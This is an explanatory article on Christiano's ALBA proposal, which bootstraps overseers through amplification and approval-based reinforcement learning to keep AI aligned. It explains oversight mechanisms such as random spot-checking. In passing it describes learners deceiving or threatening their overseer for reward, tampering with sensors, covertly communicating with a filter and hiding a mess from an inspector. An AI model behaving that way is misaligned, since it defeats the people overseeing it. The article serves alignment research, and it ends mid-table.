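# ALBA: Paul Christiano's 2016 algorithm for training aligned AI by bootstrapping

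## The problem ALBA was written to solve, and the ideas it drew on

ALBA, short for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization", is a procedure for training an artificial intelligence (AI) system that stays aligned, meaning that it serves its user well, even after it becomes more capable than the user. Paul Christiano, then a PhD student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, published it on his blog on 23 February 2016. The procedure starts with a human overseer and alternates between two steps. First, the overseer's scores train a fast agent. Then that agent gets much more time to think, which makes it a slower but stronger overseer for the next fast agent.

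### Rewards and proxies

ALBA builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. In most modern systems a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network in many small steps so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Over an episode of T steps, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]. The formula doesn't specify where the rewards come from, so somebody has to supply them through a scoring rule, a sensor or a button.

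The ALBA post starts from the problem that engineers can train a system only on what they can measure. Christiano's example is traffic routing. People want a road network that serves them well, which depends on journey length, safety, noise and much that nobody has written down. No instrument measures all of that, so an engineer has to reward a measurable proxy, such as average journey time. The proxy does little harm while the router is weak, because almost the only way it can find to cut journey times is to spread cars more sensibly over the roads. A much stronger optimiser could also send lorries past schools, make long trips so unpleasant that people give them up, or interfere with the sensors. The proxy tracks the real aim over the range of behaviour the engineer had in mind, and hard optimisation pushes the system out of that range.

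Putting a person in charge of the reward works less well as the learner becomes more capable. In *Scalable AI control*, one of his posts that was copied to Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, Christiano imagines a learner whose user presses a button whenever it has done as asked. He thought this arrangement was fine for the systems of the time. But if the learner plans parties better than its user, for example, the user can no longer grade its plans usefully, and training will push it towards plans that look good to the user over plans that are good. A capable enough learner may also find that deceiving or threatening the user gets it more reward than serving them. By contrast, the same learner would use all its party-planning skill if its own income depended on the party's profits. Christiano defined the control problem as closing this gap between how well AI systems can serve human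 values and how well they can serve other values.

Christiano guessed that the gap would not open even if nothing were done to prevent it, because people would learn to build systems that do what they want by the time they could build systems capable of much. His analysis assumes that reinforcement learning, broadly understood, stays dominant, which he called "plausible though unlikely", and that nobody gets better at designing rewards, which he thought implausible. He chose this unfavourable case as a stress test and designed ALBA to handle it.

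### The demand for scale and low cost

The stress test led Christiano to a standard for judging proposals. He called a technique scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as the underlying learning algorithms improve. He had in mind ordinary progress such as faster computers, better optimisers and richer classes of model. For reinforcement learning, the limiting case is a system that outputs exactly the action that maximises its reward, and the reward button fails in that case.

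Imitation falls short for a different reason. Suppose engineers record an expert driver, train a network to predict the driver's actions, and use its predictions to steer a car. No matter how accurate the network becomes, the car will take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, because the human did. A system trained directly to arrive quickly, smoothly and without crashing isn't limited by human reaction time, and the imitator falls further behind it as learning algorithms improve.

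Falling behind matters because Christiano also wanted the aligned system to be cheap. *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a related post copied on Arbital, states this demand most clearly. It says that for every task X that people can automate at a cost c, the safe method should achieve X at a cost not much more than c, and in a way the operator would be happy with. For example, if a training method can produce a system that designs a rocket because the rocket helps it make paperclips, people ought to be able to get the rocket designed without side effects they would object to. Christiano thought that making future systems 1% harder to deploy would be great, as would a constant amount of work for each new problem. He would not accept a method that relied on insights nobody yet had, or on additional work that was large compared with all of AI research.

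Aligned AI needs to be nearly as efficient as unaligned AI because the two compete. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides from January 2017, takes whatever AI works in practice as a "benchmark" and asks for an "aligned analog" built from the same ingredients. The analog should be nearly as efficient as the benchmark and remain so as the ingredients improve. If it is much less efficient, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. Preventing this is then a legal and political problem, which is harder the larger the gap in efficiency. Each kind of AI needs its own analog. The slides present bootstrapped rewards as the analog for model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from reward without building an explicit model of its surroundings, and list anything beyond that as further work.

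Requiring both scale and low cost rules out the two most obvious safe designs. Having a person check every decision costs far too much, and an AI that copies a person can't perform much above the human level.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano already had a candidate for the reward. In an essay of 1 December 2014, preserved as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he described a human named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give that action if he considered it at length, and then it takes the action with the highest expected rating:

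a* = argmaxₐ E[rating by Hugh of a]

A goal-directed agent maximises E[U(outcome) | a] instead, where U scores the state of the world that the action brings about.

Maximising approval differs from pursuing an ordinary goal because Hugh scores the action itself, not its results. He judges it in advance, based on his own understanding of it. A goal-directed chess player makes the moves that win, including moves whose point Hugh cannot see, while an approval-directed one makes the moves that Hugh would think good. A plan that works only through consequences Hugh has failed to foresee earns no credit. This rules out some brilliant plans, but also the disastrous ones, provided Hugh isn't fooled by the description.

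Arthur acts only on what looks good both to itself and to Hugh, which limits the quality of its decisions to the lesser of their two abilities. Christiano replied that the Hugh in the formula is hypothetical and can have far more time and help than the real one. He can deliberate for hours over a choice that Arthur makes in an instant. He can also rate very small choices, such as which branch of a chess game to explore next. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and each one reflects that much thought, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

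Hugh's scoring has to reflect risk, and the essay on Arbital gives an example of how it can fail to. Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggested that Hugh should either rate actions by what Arthur could know beforehand or make the penalty for needless caution small compared with the penalty for a collapse. Under the second remedy, if needless caution scored, say, 0.995 and a fatal crossing 0, staying put would have an expected rating of about 0.995 against 0.99 for driving, so Arthur would stay.

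About a year after the first essay, Christiano returned to the comparison with goal-directed agents in a post preserved on Arbital as *Abstract approval-direction*. To judge a whole future, a person might have to think about billions of years and about worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Judging an action is much easier because the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows. For example, suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. An overseer who works from the same evidence for at least as long as the AI does can reward the right choice without ever learning where the diamond is. Christiano considered the idea practical because real people with real AI assistants could produce such ratings and use them as training data. He listed as an open question whether those assistants can help the overseer understand everything the AI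 understands.

Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail more gently. If the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent, Arthur, becomes careless and somebody notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake. The argument is informal, and Christiano conceded a serious exception to it. When real people supply the ratings, training favours actions that look good to them, including actions whose description alone distorts their judgement. Some safety researchers thought this problem was fatal to the idea.

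In 2014 Christiano also thought that a blind search over possible agents, which tests their behaviour without showing how they work inside, would be a poor way to produce approval-directed agents. He later added a note withdrawing that conclusion, because he had come to believe that such a search, or the gradient-based training behind modern neural networks, could probably produce them. ALBA depends on this revised view because it treats the learning algorithm as a box that takes in scores and puts out an agent.

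### An agent that helps its own overseer

If the lesser of two abilities sets the limit, a very capable Arthur needs a very capable Hugh. The 1 December essay already mentions some ways to get such an overseer. Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, or help him while he is rating. Arthur could also oversee a more powerful successor, which is the idea ALBA grew out of.

Later that month, Christiano sketched a mechanism in which a weak agent that thinks for a long time oversees a slightly smarter agent, which then oversees one slightly smarter still, until the limits of technology stop the process. To start this process, Hugh, the human overseer, consults Arthur, the agent he oversees, whenever he rates an action. Hugh also oversees the Arthur he consults, again with Arthur's help, and so on without end. The regress doesn't have to be computed in full, because Hugh rates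 only a random sample of actions and a model learns to predict his ratings. As Arthur improves, he and Hugh together produce better ratings.

The post copied as *Concrete approval-directed agents* turned the sketch into a protocol with two learners, A and B:

1. A proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system simply carries it out.
2. In the remaining 1% of cases B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the action goes ahead and B scores 0.
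3. If B objects, a human operator reviews the proposal, with as many assistants as she likes. Each assistant runs on the same protocol, except that B gets the chance to challenge every one of its proposals.
4. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, gives B the same for the challenge, and A tries again.

Christiano stressed that a programmer could write this code immediately, though he expected it to perform badly with the learning algorithms available then. The scheme depended heavily on the hope that an operator with such assistants could evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. As far as he knew, nobody had studied this kind of bootstrapping. In an earlier version, a slightly less intelligent program filtered whatever A and B showed the operator, but he dropped it when he realized that A and B might covertly communicate with the filter.

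In these schemes, an agent helps oversee copies of itself. ALBA instead uses a sequence of separate agents, in which a strengthened version of each agent scores the next.

### Distillation

An overseer that thinks for many steps about each action is too slow to run everywhere, so its judgement has to pass into something fast. The name for that step, distillation, comes from ordinary machine learning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, researchers at Google, used the word for moving what a large network has learned into a small one. The small network trains on the large network's outputs, which hold more information than the correct answers alone. A network that reads a handwritten 2 might also give some small probability to 3 and a much smaller one to 7, and those ratios show which digits resemble each other. To bring them out, the researchers divided the network's raw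 scores zᵢ by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher T flattens the distribution, so the small values count for more in training. The large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images in a standard set of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the usual way, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's softened outputs.

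Like the distillation method from Hinton's group, ALBA uses a teacher that needs a lot of computation to train a student that needs less. But ALBA's teacher is the previous agent given much more time to think, rather than a bigger network, and it scores the student's own actions instead of providing outputs to copy. If this works, the new agent can do quickly what the previous one could do only slowly.

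### Publication and funding

Christiano published two preparatory posts on 21 February 2016 and the ALBA post two days later. ALBA relies on annotated functional programming, a computing environment in which a learner can run for many steps. On 1 March he published a post on informed oversight, the problem of judging an agent that may know something relevant its overseer does not.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, supported the blog with a grant, which Christiano acknowledged in the blog's description, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. The grant was very probably the $50,000 listed in the institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, a project to shape a system's behaviour by what a human operator would have done if involved. The institute had called for proposals in the first half of 2015. The call was the first wave of a $10 million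 programme funded by Elon Musk and was to pay out about $6 million, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that recommended $1,186,000 towards the research.

Seven months after ALBA appeared, Kumar (2016) described the plan for lay readers in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a profile for the institute. A person might need several hours to assess a decision that a machine made in one second, so people would use one system to evaluate a more capable second system, and the second to help train a third. Christiano told her that in the end "it's effectively just one machine evaluating another machine's behavior". He worried that such a chain could come to resemble a large organisation, doing work too complex for any one person to follow and pursuing goals that people would not like.

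## How a small agent is made stronger by giving it more steps

Amplification turns a trained agent into ALBA's next overseer by letting it take many steps with an external memory. Christiano explained the method in *Approval-directed algorithm learning*, one of his two preparatory posts.

Simply running an agent for longer may not make it more capable, because it was trained only on short computations. A network that normally produces an action after a small, fixed amount of computation could run for a thousand times as long, using its internal state as scratch paper. But after a few times the usual number of steps, that state might be unlike anything that came up in training, and training would not have made the network's behaviour useful there. Training on long computations would fix this, but someone would have to score them. An overseer scoring the result of a thousand steps would need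 to be about as capable as the agent becomes after those steps, and ALBA doesn't have such an overseer yet.

Christiano got around this by building the long computation out of short ones. The agent only chooses one small operation at a time, in a situation that can be described in a few sentences, and this is exactly the kind of choice it is trained to make. An ordinary computer program stores the results and presents the next situation. In this role the agent is the controller, and it works in an environment called annotated functional programming.

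### Terms, views and registers

The controller works only with terms, which are short phrases in natural language that may contain other terms. A term constructor is a template for a term. For example, "the list with first item [x] and remaining items [y]" is a constructor with two slots, and filling both slots with terms makes a new term. "The empty list" is a constructor with no slots. With these two constructors, a shopping list of pears, figs and plums is four nested lists. The full list contains the list of figs and plums, which contains the list of plums, which contains the empty list.

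The controller never reads the whole nest at once. It gets a view, which shows the outermost phrase and hides what is in the slots behind pointers, labels that stand for the hidden terms. The view of a list is therefore about one sentence long whether the list has three items or three million. The controller has five to seven registers to hold its views, and those few sentences are all it has to go on when it chooses among five operations:

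- No-op changes nothing.
- Clear empties a register.
- Examine opens a slot, so that the hidden term appears as a view in a register.
- Query poses a new term, usually a question, to a fresh copy of the controller that starts with only that term in its registers. The copy's answer then appears in a register of the controller that asked.
- Return ends the run and hands a term back as the answer.

Query adds most of the agent's extra strength, because the copy can make queries of its own. The same arrangement has since appeared in work on language models, which are networks trained to predict text. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that can "call" itself on a subtask in an isolated context and "return" only the final answer. The system discards the intermediate reasoning and can keep contexts that are waiting for an answer in external storage.

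Hiding data behind pointers lets a controller that can read only a little at a time work on something very large. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of Christiano's ideas by the research organisation Ought, illustrates this with human workers who have fifteen minutes each. Without pointers, they can't sort a list of a million elements, because nobody can communicate the list to the first worker. With pointers, a worker who receives "What is #1 * #2?" can ask a colleague whether #1 equals 1 without looking at the number. HCH is the limiting case of this scheme, with people in the controller's place and no limit on queries. Christiano later combined HCH with annotated functional programming in a scheme called meta-execution.

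"Functional" refers to a style of programming that computes new values and never alters old ones. A controller that needs a sorted list has to produce a new term. The old list stays unchanged, so every pointer to it still refers to the same data. Ought imposes this restriction because if one worker could change data that a distant worker relies on, it would be much less clear what each of them should do. Without such changes, each worker only has to return whatever is most helpful to the one who asked.

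### The length of a three-item list

Suppose the question is "What is the length of [A]?", where A is the shopping list. Let B be the part of the list after the pears, C the part after the figs, and D the empty list at the end. Level 1 is the copy of the controller that received the original question, level 2 is the copy that answers level 1's query, and so on. The table shows only the newest view at each step, although registers keep their contents until the controller clears them. The layout and number of steps are illustrative, and a real controller might divide the work differently.

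| Step | Level | Newest view | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Register 1: What is the length of [A]? | Examine [A] |
| 2 | 1 | Register 2: [A] is the list with first item [p] and remaining items [B] | Query: What is the length of [B]? |
| 3 | 2 | Register 1: What is the length of [B]? | Examine [B] |
| 4 | 2 | Register 2: [B] is the list with first item [q] and remaining items [C] | Query: What is the length of [C]? |
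| 5 | 3 | Register 1: What is the length of [C]? | Examine [C] |
| 6 | 3 | Register 2: [C] is the list with first item [r] and remaining items [D] | Query: What is the length of [D]? |
| 7 | 4 | Register 1: What is the length of [D]? | Examine [D] |
| 8 | 4 | Register 2: [D] is the empty list | Return: zero |
| 9 | 3 | Register 3: The length of [D] is zero | Query: What is zero plus one? |
| 10 | 3 | Register 4: Zero plus one is one | Return: one |
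| 11 | 2 | Register 3: The length of [C] is one | Query: What is one plus one? |
| 12 | 2 | Register 4: One plus one is two | Return: two |
| 13 | 1 | Register 3: The length of [B] is two | Query: What is two plus one? |
| 14 | 1 | Register 4: Two plus one is three | Return: three |

The controller takes four steps for each item and two for the empty list, so three items take 3 × 4 + 2 = 14 steps. This excludes the work inside the three additions, which further copies do. A list of N items takes 4N + 2 steps and N additions.

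None of the 14 steps requires the ability to count a list. The controller only has to recognise an empty list, pass on a pointer and ask for 1 to be added. It never sees more than four short phrases at a time, and it doesn't find out that the list is about fruit. Yet the whole system can find the length of any list, which the controller couldn't do in a single step. The system is also much slower. At a tenth of a second per step, three items take 1.4 seconds, while a million items take 4,000,002 steps, or more than four and a half days, not counting the time for additions. ALBA likewise gives up speed for ability when it turns an agent into an overseer. Christiano makes the separate claim that the larger system stays as aligned as its controller.

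Counting takes only one line of ordinary code, but the environment is meant for questions that nobody knows how to program, such as how good a proposed action is. The same operations apply to those questions because the terms are in natural language. In one of Ought's examples, the question is how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. The worker asks for the volume of a dime, then for a few ways to approach the task, and gets back a pointer to a list of five approaches. The worker then acts to try each of them.

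### Scoring one operation at a time

The controller learns from scores given to single operations. At step 9, for example, a reviewer can see from the registers that the question is the length of [C], that [C] has a first item followed by [D], and that [D] has length zero. Asking for zero plus one is a good operation. Returning "zero" would be a mistake, and examining the first item would waste a step. The reviewer can grade all three options without knowing how the controller got there or what it will do next.

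This works only because the phrases have their ordinary meaning and keep it throughout training. Christiano contrasted them with an operation such as "write the input to memory location 1724", which is good only if the controller later looks in that location and treats what it finds there as the input. To score the operation, a reviewer would have to predict the controller's later behaviour, which training keeps changing. The statement that [D] has length zero is true or false regardless of which controller reads it next.

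The alternative is to train the controller end to end. Engineers run the whole computation, compare the final answer with the correct one, and adjust the controller to make successful runs more likely. They don't need to know what location 1724 means, because the controller can store information in any form it can read back later. It may also discover methods that no reviewer would have thought of.

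But end-to-end training needs someone who can recognise a correct final answer, and ALBA has no one who can do that for long computations. End-to-end training also gives a single reward for all 14 choices in the list example, so one bad operation can lower the reward for 13 good ones, and a lucky error can be rewarded. Approval-based training scores each operation separately and doesn't need a final answer. However, it limits the controller to steps whose purpose its reviewer can see, much as an approval-directed agent is limited to actions its overseer would endorse.

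People who train language models to do mathematics face the same choice between rewarding answers and rewarding steps. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which is about the pitfalls of rewarding answers alone, uses a language model to check solutions step by step. A program cuts the solution into steps, and the model judges whether each one follows from the problem and the steps before it. To judge a step, this verifier has to read everything before it, and it also reads the later steps to understand where the solution is going, whereas ALBA's reviewer should need only the registers.

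### What the environment makes possible

Christiano claimed that annotated functional programming is universal, meaning that with a competent controller it can carry out any computation a computer can. Ought sketches an argument for this for a mechanism with queries and pointers. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Workers can imitate it if pointers link each cell of the tape to its neighbours and each worker carries out one step, which requires seeing only the current cell.

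Universality alone is a weak assurance. It means the environment doesn't limit what the system can compute, but a useful task might still take too many steps, and a controller of modest ability might never find a good way to divide it up.

The other strength Christiano claimed was that correctness is local: whether an operation is right depends only on what is in the registers at that moment. He thought this might make the controller easier to train as well as easier to review. There is now some experimental support for the idea. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained two versions of a small language model to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with all arithmetic done modulo 10, so that only the last digit counts. One version read the complete record of the computation so far. The other read only the subproblem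 in progress. If x is the complete record and Π(x) the visible part, the second model can learn only rules of the form

f(x) = g(Π(x))

In ALBA the registers play the part of Π(x), and g is the controller.

Both versions got at least 99.6% of the answers right on records no longer than those in training, which ran to at most 595 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). On records 1.25 to 1.5 times that limit, the model that read everything fell to 24.5%, while the one that read only the current subproblem stayed at 99.3%. Beyond five times the limit, the first model scored 9.7%, about what guessing a digit would give, and the second scored 76.4%. The first model's decline also illustrates, on a small scale, why ALBA can't simply run its agent for longer.

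Yang and colleagues attributed the collapse to shortcuts. To test this, they arranged the training data so that a value deep inside the record always equalled the final answer, then broke that link in the test. The model with the full record gave the planted value in 92.7% of cases and the right answer in 7.0%. The other model, which had no access to the planted value, was right in 87.3% of cases.

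The experiment's data already divided every expression into the right subproblems, which favours local training. The experiment also doesn't guarantee that local training will work on new kinds of subproblems. The local model's accuracy fell most on the longest records, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. ALBA's short views and small number of registers should make this length problem less common.

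Ought also raises the worry that every worker might act sensibly on the part they can see, yet the whole computation could go wrong without anyone being able to notice. This can't happen with the shopping list, because each phrase is true and together they give the right length. The risk is more serious for a question like whether a plan is wise, because there may be no agreed way to combine the parts.

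### Sentences in, sentences out

Christiano conceded that natural language made the controller's job harder. At every step, the controller has to turn several sentences into several others, which was difficult for a network to learn in 2016. A numerical code might have suited the networks of the time better, but a reviewer could not have read it.

Language models have removed much of this difficulty, since they can routinely read a few sentences and write a few more. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) got existing models to work in a way that resembles examine and query just by instructing them. They put a long text in a programming environment outside the model. The model starts with the text's length and a short extract, then writes code that looks at pieces of the text and sends questions about them to other copies of the model or to a smaller one.

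One test required comparing pairs of entries in a text of about 32,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly. It scored 43.9 with the environment but no queries, 58.0 with one level of queries, and 76.0 with three. The gain is large, but the test had only 20 questions, and more than half of the gain came from the environment alone. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, did no better with three levels (21.1) than with one (23.1), which Zhang and colleagues attributed to programming errors that it carried from one call to the next. Their models also write whole programs with loops, which are harder to review than a single ALBA operation, and nobody scores the individual steps.

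*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ALBA's tiny steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving 20 disks between three pegs takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. Each call to a language model received the current position and produced one move and the next position. Independent calls voted on every move, and the system completed the puzzle without an error. Fairly small models were good enough, including ones with no special training in reasoning. However, the researchers defined the steps in advance, whereas ALBA's controller has to work out its own queries.

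Some steps remain hard even after such a division. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used one isolated call per move, with the winning strategy in the prompt, for a puzzle in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models rarely erred on most moves, but on a few the chance of error rose above one half, and they kept making the same mistake, so voting didn't help. With isolated calls, OpenAI's o4-mini failed beyond n = 11, which takes 143 moves. It reached n = 13, or 195 moves, when the system had it work out eight moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed. Unlike an isolated call, ALBA's controller can ask another copy about a doubtful step before committing to it, but a copy with the same training may well repeat the mistake.

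## The algorithm step by step, and what it costs to run

ALBA uses the strengthened agent only to score the next learner's actions. The rest of the procedure is reinforcement learning on a task that Christiano reduced to a single step.

### The learner's task

In each episode the learner receives an input x, produces an output y, and then gets a reward r between 0 and 1 and an observation z, which is any other information it can learn from. For an agent that answers letters, x is the letter, y is the reply, r is the reply's grade, and z might be what the correspondent wrote back. The episode then ends, so the learner maximises the expected value of a single reward, E[r], rather than a sum of rewards over many steps.

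Any algorithm that improves at this task will do. A policy-gradient method, for example, tries an output and then changes the network's weights by a small multiple of

g = r · ∇ log π(y|x)

The factor after r is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely the next time x comes up. Multiplying by r makes the change larger after a good output than after a poor one. Suppose the only outputs are "send" and "wait", each with probability 0.5, and the reward is 0.9 for sending and 0.4 for waiting. If one weight controls the odds of sending (through the usual logistic curve), the direction is +0.5 for sending and −0.5 for waiting. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 when the learner sends and 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.20 when it waits. The average is 0.125, so sending becomes more likely over many episodes. A single estimate can point the wrong way, as it does here whenever the learner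 waits, but the average is exactly the slope of the expected reward.

This estimate requires a score only for the output the learner tried, so the overseer doesn't have to know the best output or explain how to improve on a bad one.

ALBA also assumes that episodes are independent, meaning that the learner tries to do well in the current episode and never gives up reward in it to get more in later ones. In *Problem*, a post on getting safe AI from this kind of reinforcement learning, Christiano called the assumption "apparently optimistic". But he noted that most existing algorithms either fit it already or need only trivial changes, and that engineers can often enforce it crudely by resetting the learner between episodes. The assumption matters a good deal when the reward comes from an overseer, because a learner that also sought reward in later episodes might accept a low score now for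 an action that made the overseer give higher scores later.

### Learning from a few scores

The overseer in ALBA is slow by design, so it can't score every episode. Christiano's solution was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner sees its reward in only a small share of episodes but still has to do well in all of them. ALBA asks for a score in every episode early in training, when the learner knows almost nothing, and after that only with a small probability ε. Over a million episodes, with scores for the first 5,000 and ε = 0.001 from then on, the overseer gives about

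5,000 + 0.001 × 995,000 = 5,995

scores, or one for every 167 episodes.

The simplest way to handle the other 994,005 episodes is to throw them away and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, but this makes learning very slow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems that Christiano co-wrote, drew on his essay about the idea and suggested that a better algorithm would look for easy-to-get signals that predict the real reward, and learn when to trust them. For example, a cleaning robot's real reward might be based on a person's detailed inspection of the office. The robot could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of the inspection fairly well, and later that a check for visible dirt also predicts it and takes even less effort. In ALBA, the observation z can supply signals like these.

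Signals like these are the same kind of proxy that causes trouble under hard optimisation, but occasional true scores reduce the risk. If the robot sweeps a mess under the rug and the inspector looks there, visible dirt stops predicting the result of the inspection. A robot that is trying to do well on the inspection therefore has no reason to hide the mess, provided it expects the inspector to look.

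In *ai control on cheap*, another of Christiano's posts copied to Arbital, he gave a simple formula for combining the two kinds of reward. Let R be a cheap reward that is available in every episode, such as the money an agent earned, and let S be the overseer's score. The learner gets R every time. In a random fraction ε of episodes the overseer also scores the action, and the learner gets a correction of (S − R)/ε on top. On average this comes to

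R + ε × (S − R)/ε = S

so the learner is trained on the overseer's score even though it rarely sees it.

Suppose R gives an action 0.8, the overseer would give it 0.7, and ε is 0.01. In 99 episodes out of 100, the learner gets 0.8. In the remaining one, it gets 0.8 − 0.1/0.01 = −9.2. The average is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × (−9.2) = 0.7, which is the overseer's score. But the reward now has a standard deviation of about 1.0, and this noise slows learning. Without R, the learner would get 70 once in a hundred episodes and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of about 7.0. A better proxy reduces the noise further, so Christiano suggested training a model to predict S and using its predictions in place of R. He thought ε could then be about as small as the model's typical error. If the predictions are usually off by 0.01 and ε is 0.01, each correction is about 1 in size, no bigger than the range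 of the rewards.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020, first presented at a 2016 workshop) studies how often a learner should ask for feedback. The learner sees a reward only if it asks to, and each request deducts a fixed amount from its total reward. In the simplest case, it chooses repeatedly among a few actions whose average rewards never change. Its best strategy is then to ask for a number of rounds and stop for good. If asking isn't worthwhile in one round, it won't be in the next, because the learner will know no more and will have less time to use what it finds out.

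Learning is also harder when each reward the learner observes adds a fixed amount to its loss. In the worst case, its total loss over n rounds, compared with always taking the best action without observing any rewards, grows in proportion to n^(2/3), rather than the n^(1/2) that applies when observing rewards adds no loss. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds. The difference comes from pairs of actions that are nearly as good as each other. When observations add no loss, the learner loses almost nothing by confusing the two actions. When each observation adds the same fixed loss, the many observations needed to tell them apart add up.

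Like this strategy, ALBA's schedule collects most of its scores early, but the rate never falls to zero. The actions Krueger and colleagues studied stay the same, whereas ALBA's learner keeps changing and meeting new situations. In *ai control on cheap* Christiano argued that a capable agent needs very little feedback just to learn what the overseer wants, since it could predict many of the scores. He argued that the minimum rate of oversight is set by adversarial errors, the kind an opponent would pick. Scoring episodes at random helps with these errors as long as the learner can't predict which episodes the overseer will check.

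### The throttle

The overseer's scores are worth learning from only if the overseer judges actions better than the learner does. A strong learning algorithm with a large network might become better at this than its overseer during training, so ALBA includes a throttle. This is a setting, such as the size of the network or the length of training, that keeps the learner's capacity below the overseer's. The first problem listed in Christiano's January 2017 slides is that the expert has to train an agent weaker than itself.

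The throttle takes away some of the capacity that amplification adds. Capacity has no units, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the human has a capacity of 100, the throttle holds each learner to 80% of its overseer's capacity, and amplification doubles a learner's capacity. Then A₁ has 80, B₁ has 160, A₂ has 128, B₂ has 256 and A₃ has about 205. Each level is 1.6 times as capable as the one before, and the second learner already has more capacity than the human. If amplification multiplied capacity by only 1.2, B₁ would have 96, less than the human it replaced, and every later level would be weaker still. With this throttle, capacity grows from level to level only if amplification multiplies it by more than 1/0.8 = 1.25.

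A single number can also be hard to choose in practice. A learner could be better than its overseer at arithmetic but worse at judging people, and it isn't clear what network size would be right then.

Each level throttles the learner less than the one before. By the last level, the throttle should no longer limit the learner, because the finished agent has to keep up with unaligned ones.

### The two sequences

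ALBA builds a sequence of overseers, B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on, and a sequence of learners, A₁, A₂, up to A_N. Each learner takes a situation s as input and outputs an action a. C is the record of the computation the learner used to choose a.

- B₀(s, a, C) is the score a human gives to action a in situation s.
- Aₙ is the learner that results from training with the reward r = Bₙ₋₁(s, a, C), under the throttle for level n.
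- Bₙ(s, a, C) is the number that comes back when Aₙ runs for many steps as the controller in annotated functional programming, on the question of how good action a is in situation s.

The overseer gets the record C because the action alone may not show why the learner chose it. The overseer may still be unable to use that record.

The whole procedure is short in pseudocode. The names ALBA and amplify come from *alba*, the code repository Christiano later published as paulfchristiano.

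```
ALBA(H, N):
    B[0] = H                          # the human overseer
    for n = 1 to N:
        A[n] = train(B[n-1], throttle[n])
        B[n] = amplify(A[n])          # unnecessary when n = N
    return A[N]

train(B, throttle):
    A = a new learner, limited by throttle
    for each episode:
        s = the next situation
        a, C = A(s)                   # the action and the record
        if training is at an early stage, or with probability ε:
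            r = B(s, a, C)
            update A using r and z
        else:
            update A using z alone
    return A
```

Only A_N ever acts in the world. The earlier learners exist to become overseers, and nobody needs them once training is over.

This affects how the earlier learners must be trained. Aₙ will work as a controller, so its training must include the situations a controller faces, each consisting of a few short phrases in registers. Its actions there are operations such as examine and query. A learner trained only on letters from the public would be no use for judging how good a reply is.

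### A run with three learners

Suppose a housing company wants an agent to answer messages from its tenants, and a tenant writes that the radiator has been cold since last night and that the baby has a cough. Let N be 3, with amplification taking 1,000 steps and A₁ and A₂ doing only controller work.

A₁ is trained first, with a human scoring the operations it proposes. In one episode, a register holds the question "How good is [reply] as an answer to [message]?" and A₁ proposes asking a copy of itself "How urgent is [message]?" The human reads a few phrases, thinks for a minute, and gives the operation 0.9, because judging the reply requires knowing how urgent the message is. In another episode, A₁ proposes clearing the register that holds the question and gets 0. After many such episodes, A₁ is a fast controller with limited ability, and its individual steps are about as sensible as a throttled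 learner can produce.

The human has finished, and B₁, which is A₁ run for 1,000 steps, scores A₂. A₂ is a larger learner that trains on the same kind of situation. In one episode it proposes a subtler query: "What would happen to the people in [message] if [reply] took two days to have any effect?" To score this operation, B₁ checks whether the registers already hold the answer, whether the answer would change the final judgement, and whether a simpler query would do as well. It combines the results into a score of 0.8. A₁ could not have judged the query in one step, but it can do so over 1,000 small steps.

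The last learner, A₃, trains on tenants' messages, and its replies are scored by B₂, which is A₂ run for 1,000 steps. A₃ first responds to the message about the radiator by booking an engineer for Thursday. B₂ considers who lives in the flat, how cold it will get, how soon an engineer could come and what else the company could offer, and gives the reply 0.2. Later A₃ tries sending an engineer the same day and lending the tenant an electric heater, and gets 0.9. The policy-gradient update makes replies like this more likely. Once training ends, A₃ answers each new message in one step.

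| Learner | What it trains on | Who scores it | Price of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | Controller operations | B₀, the human | A minute of the human's time |
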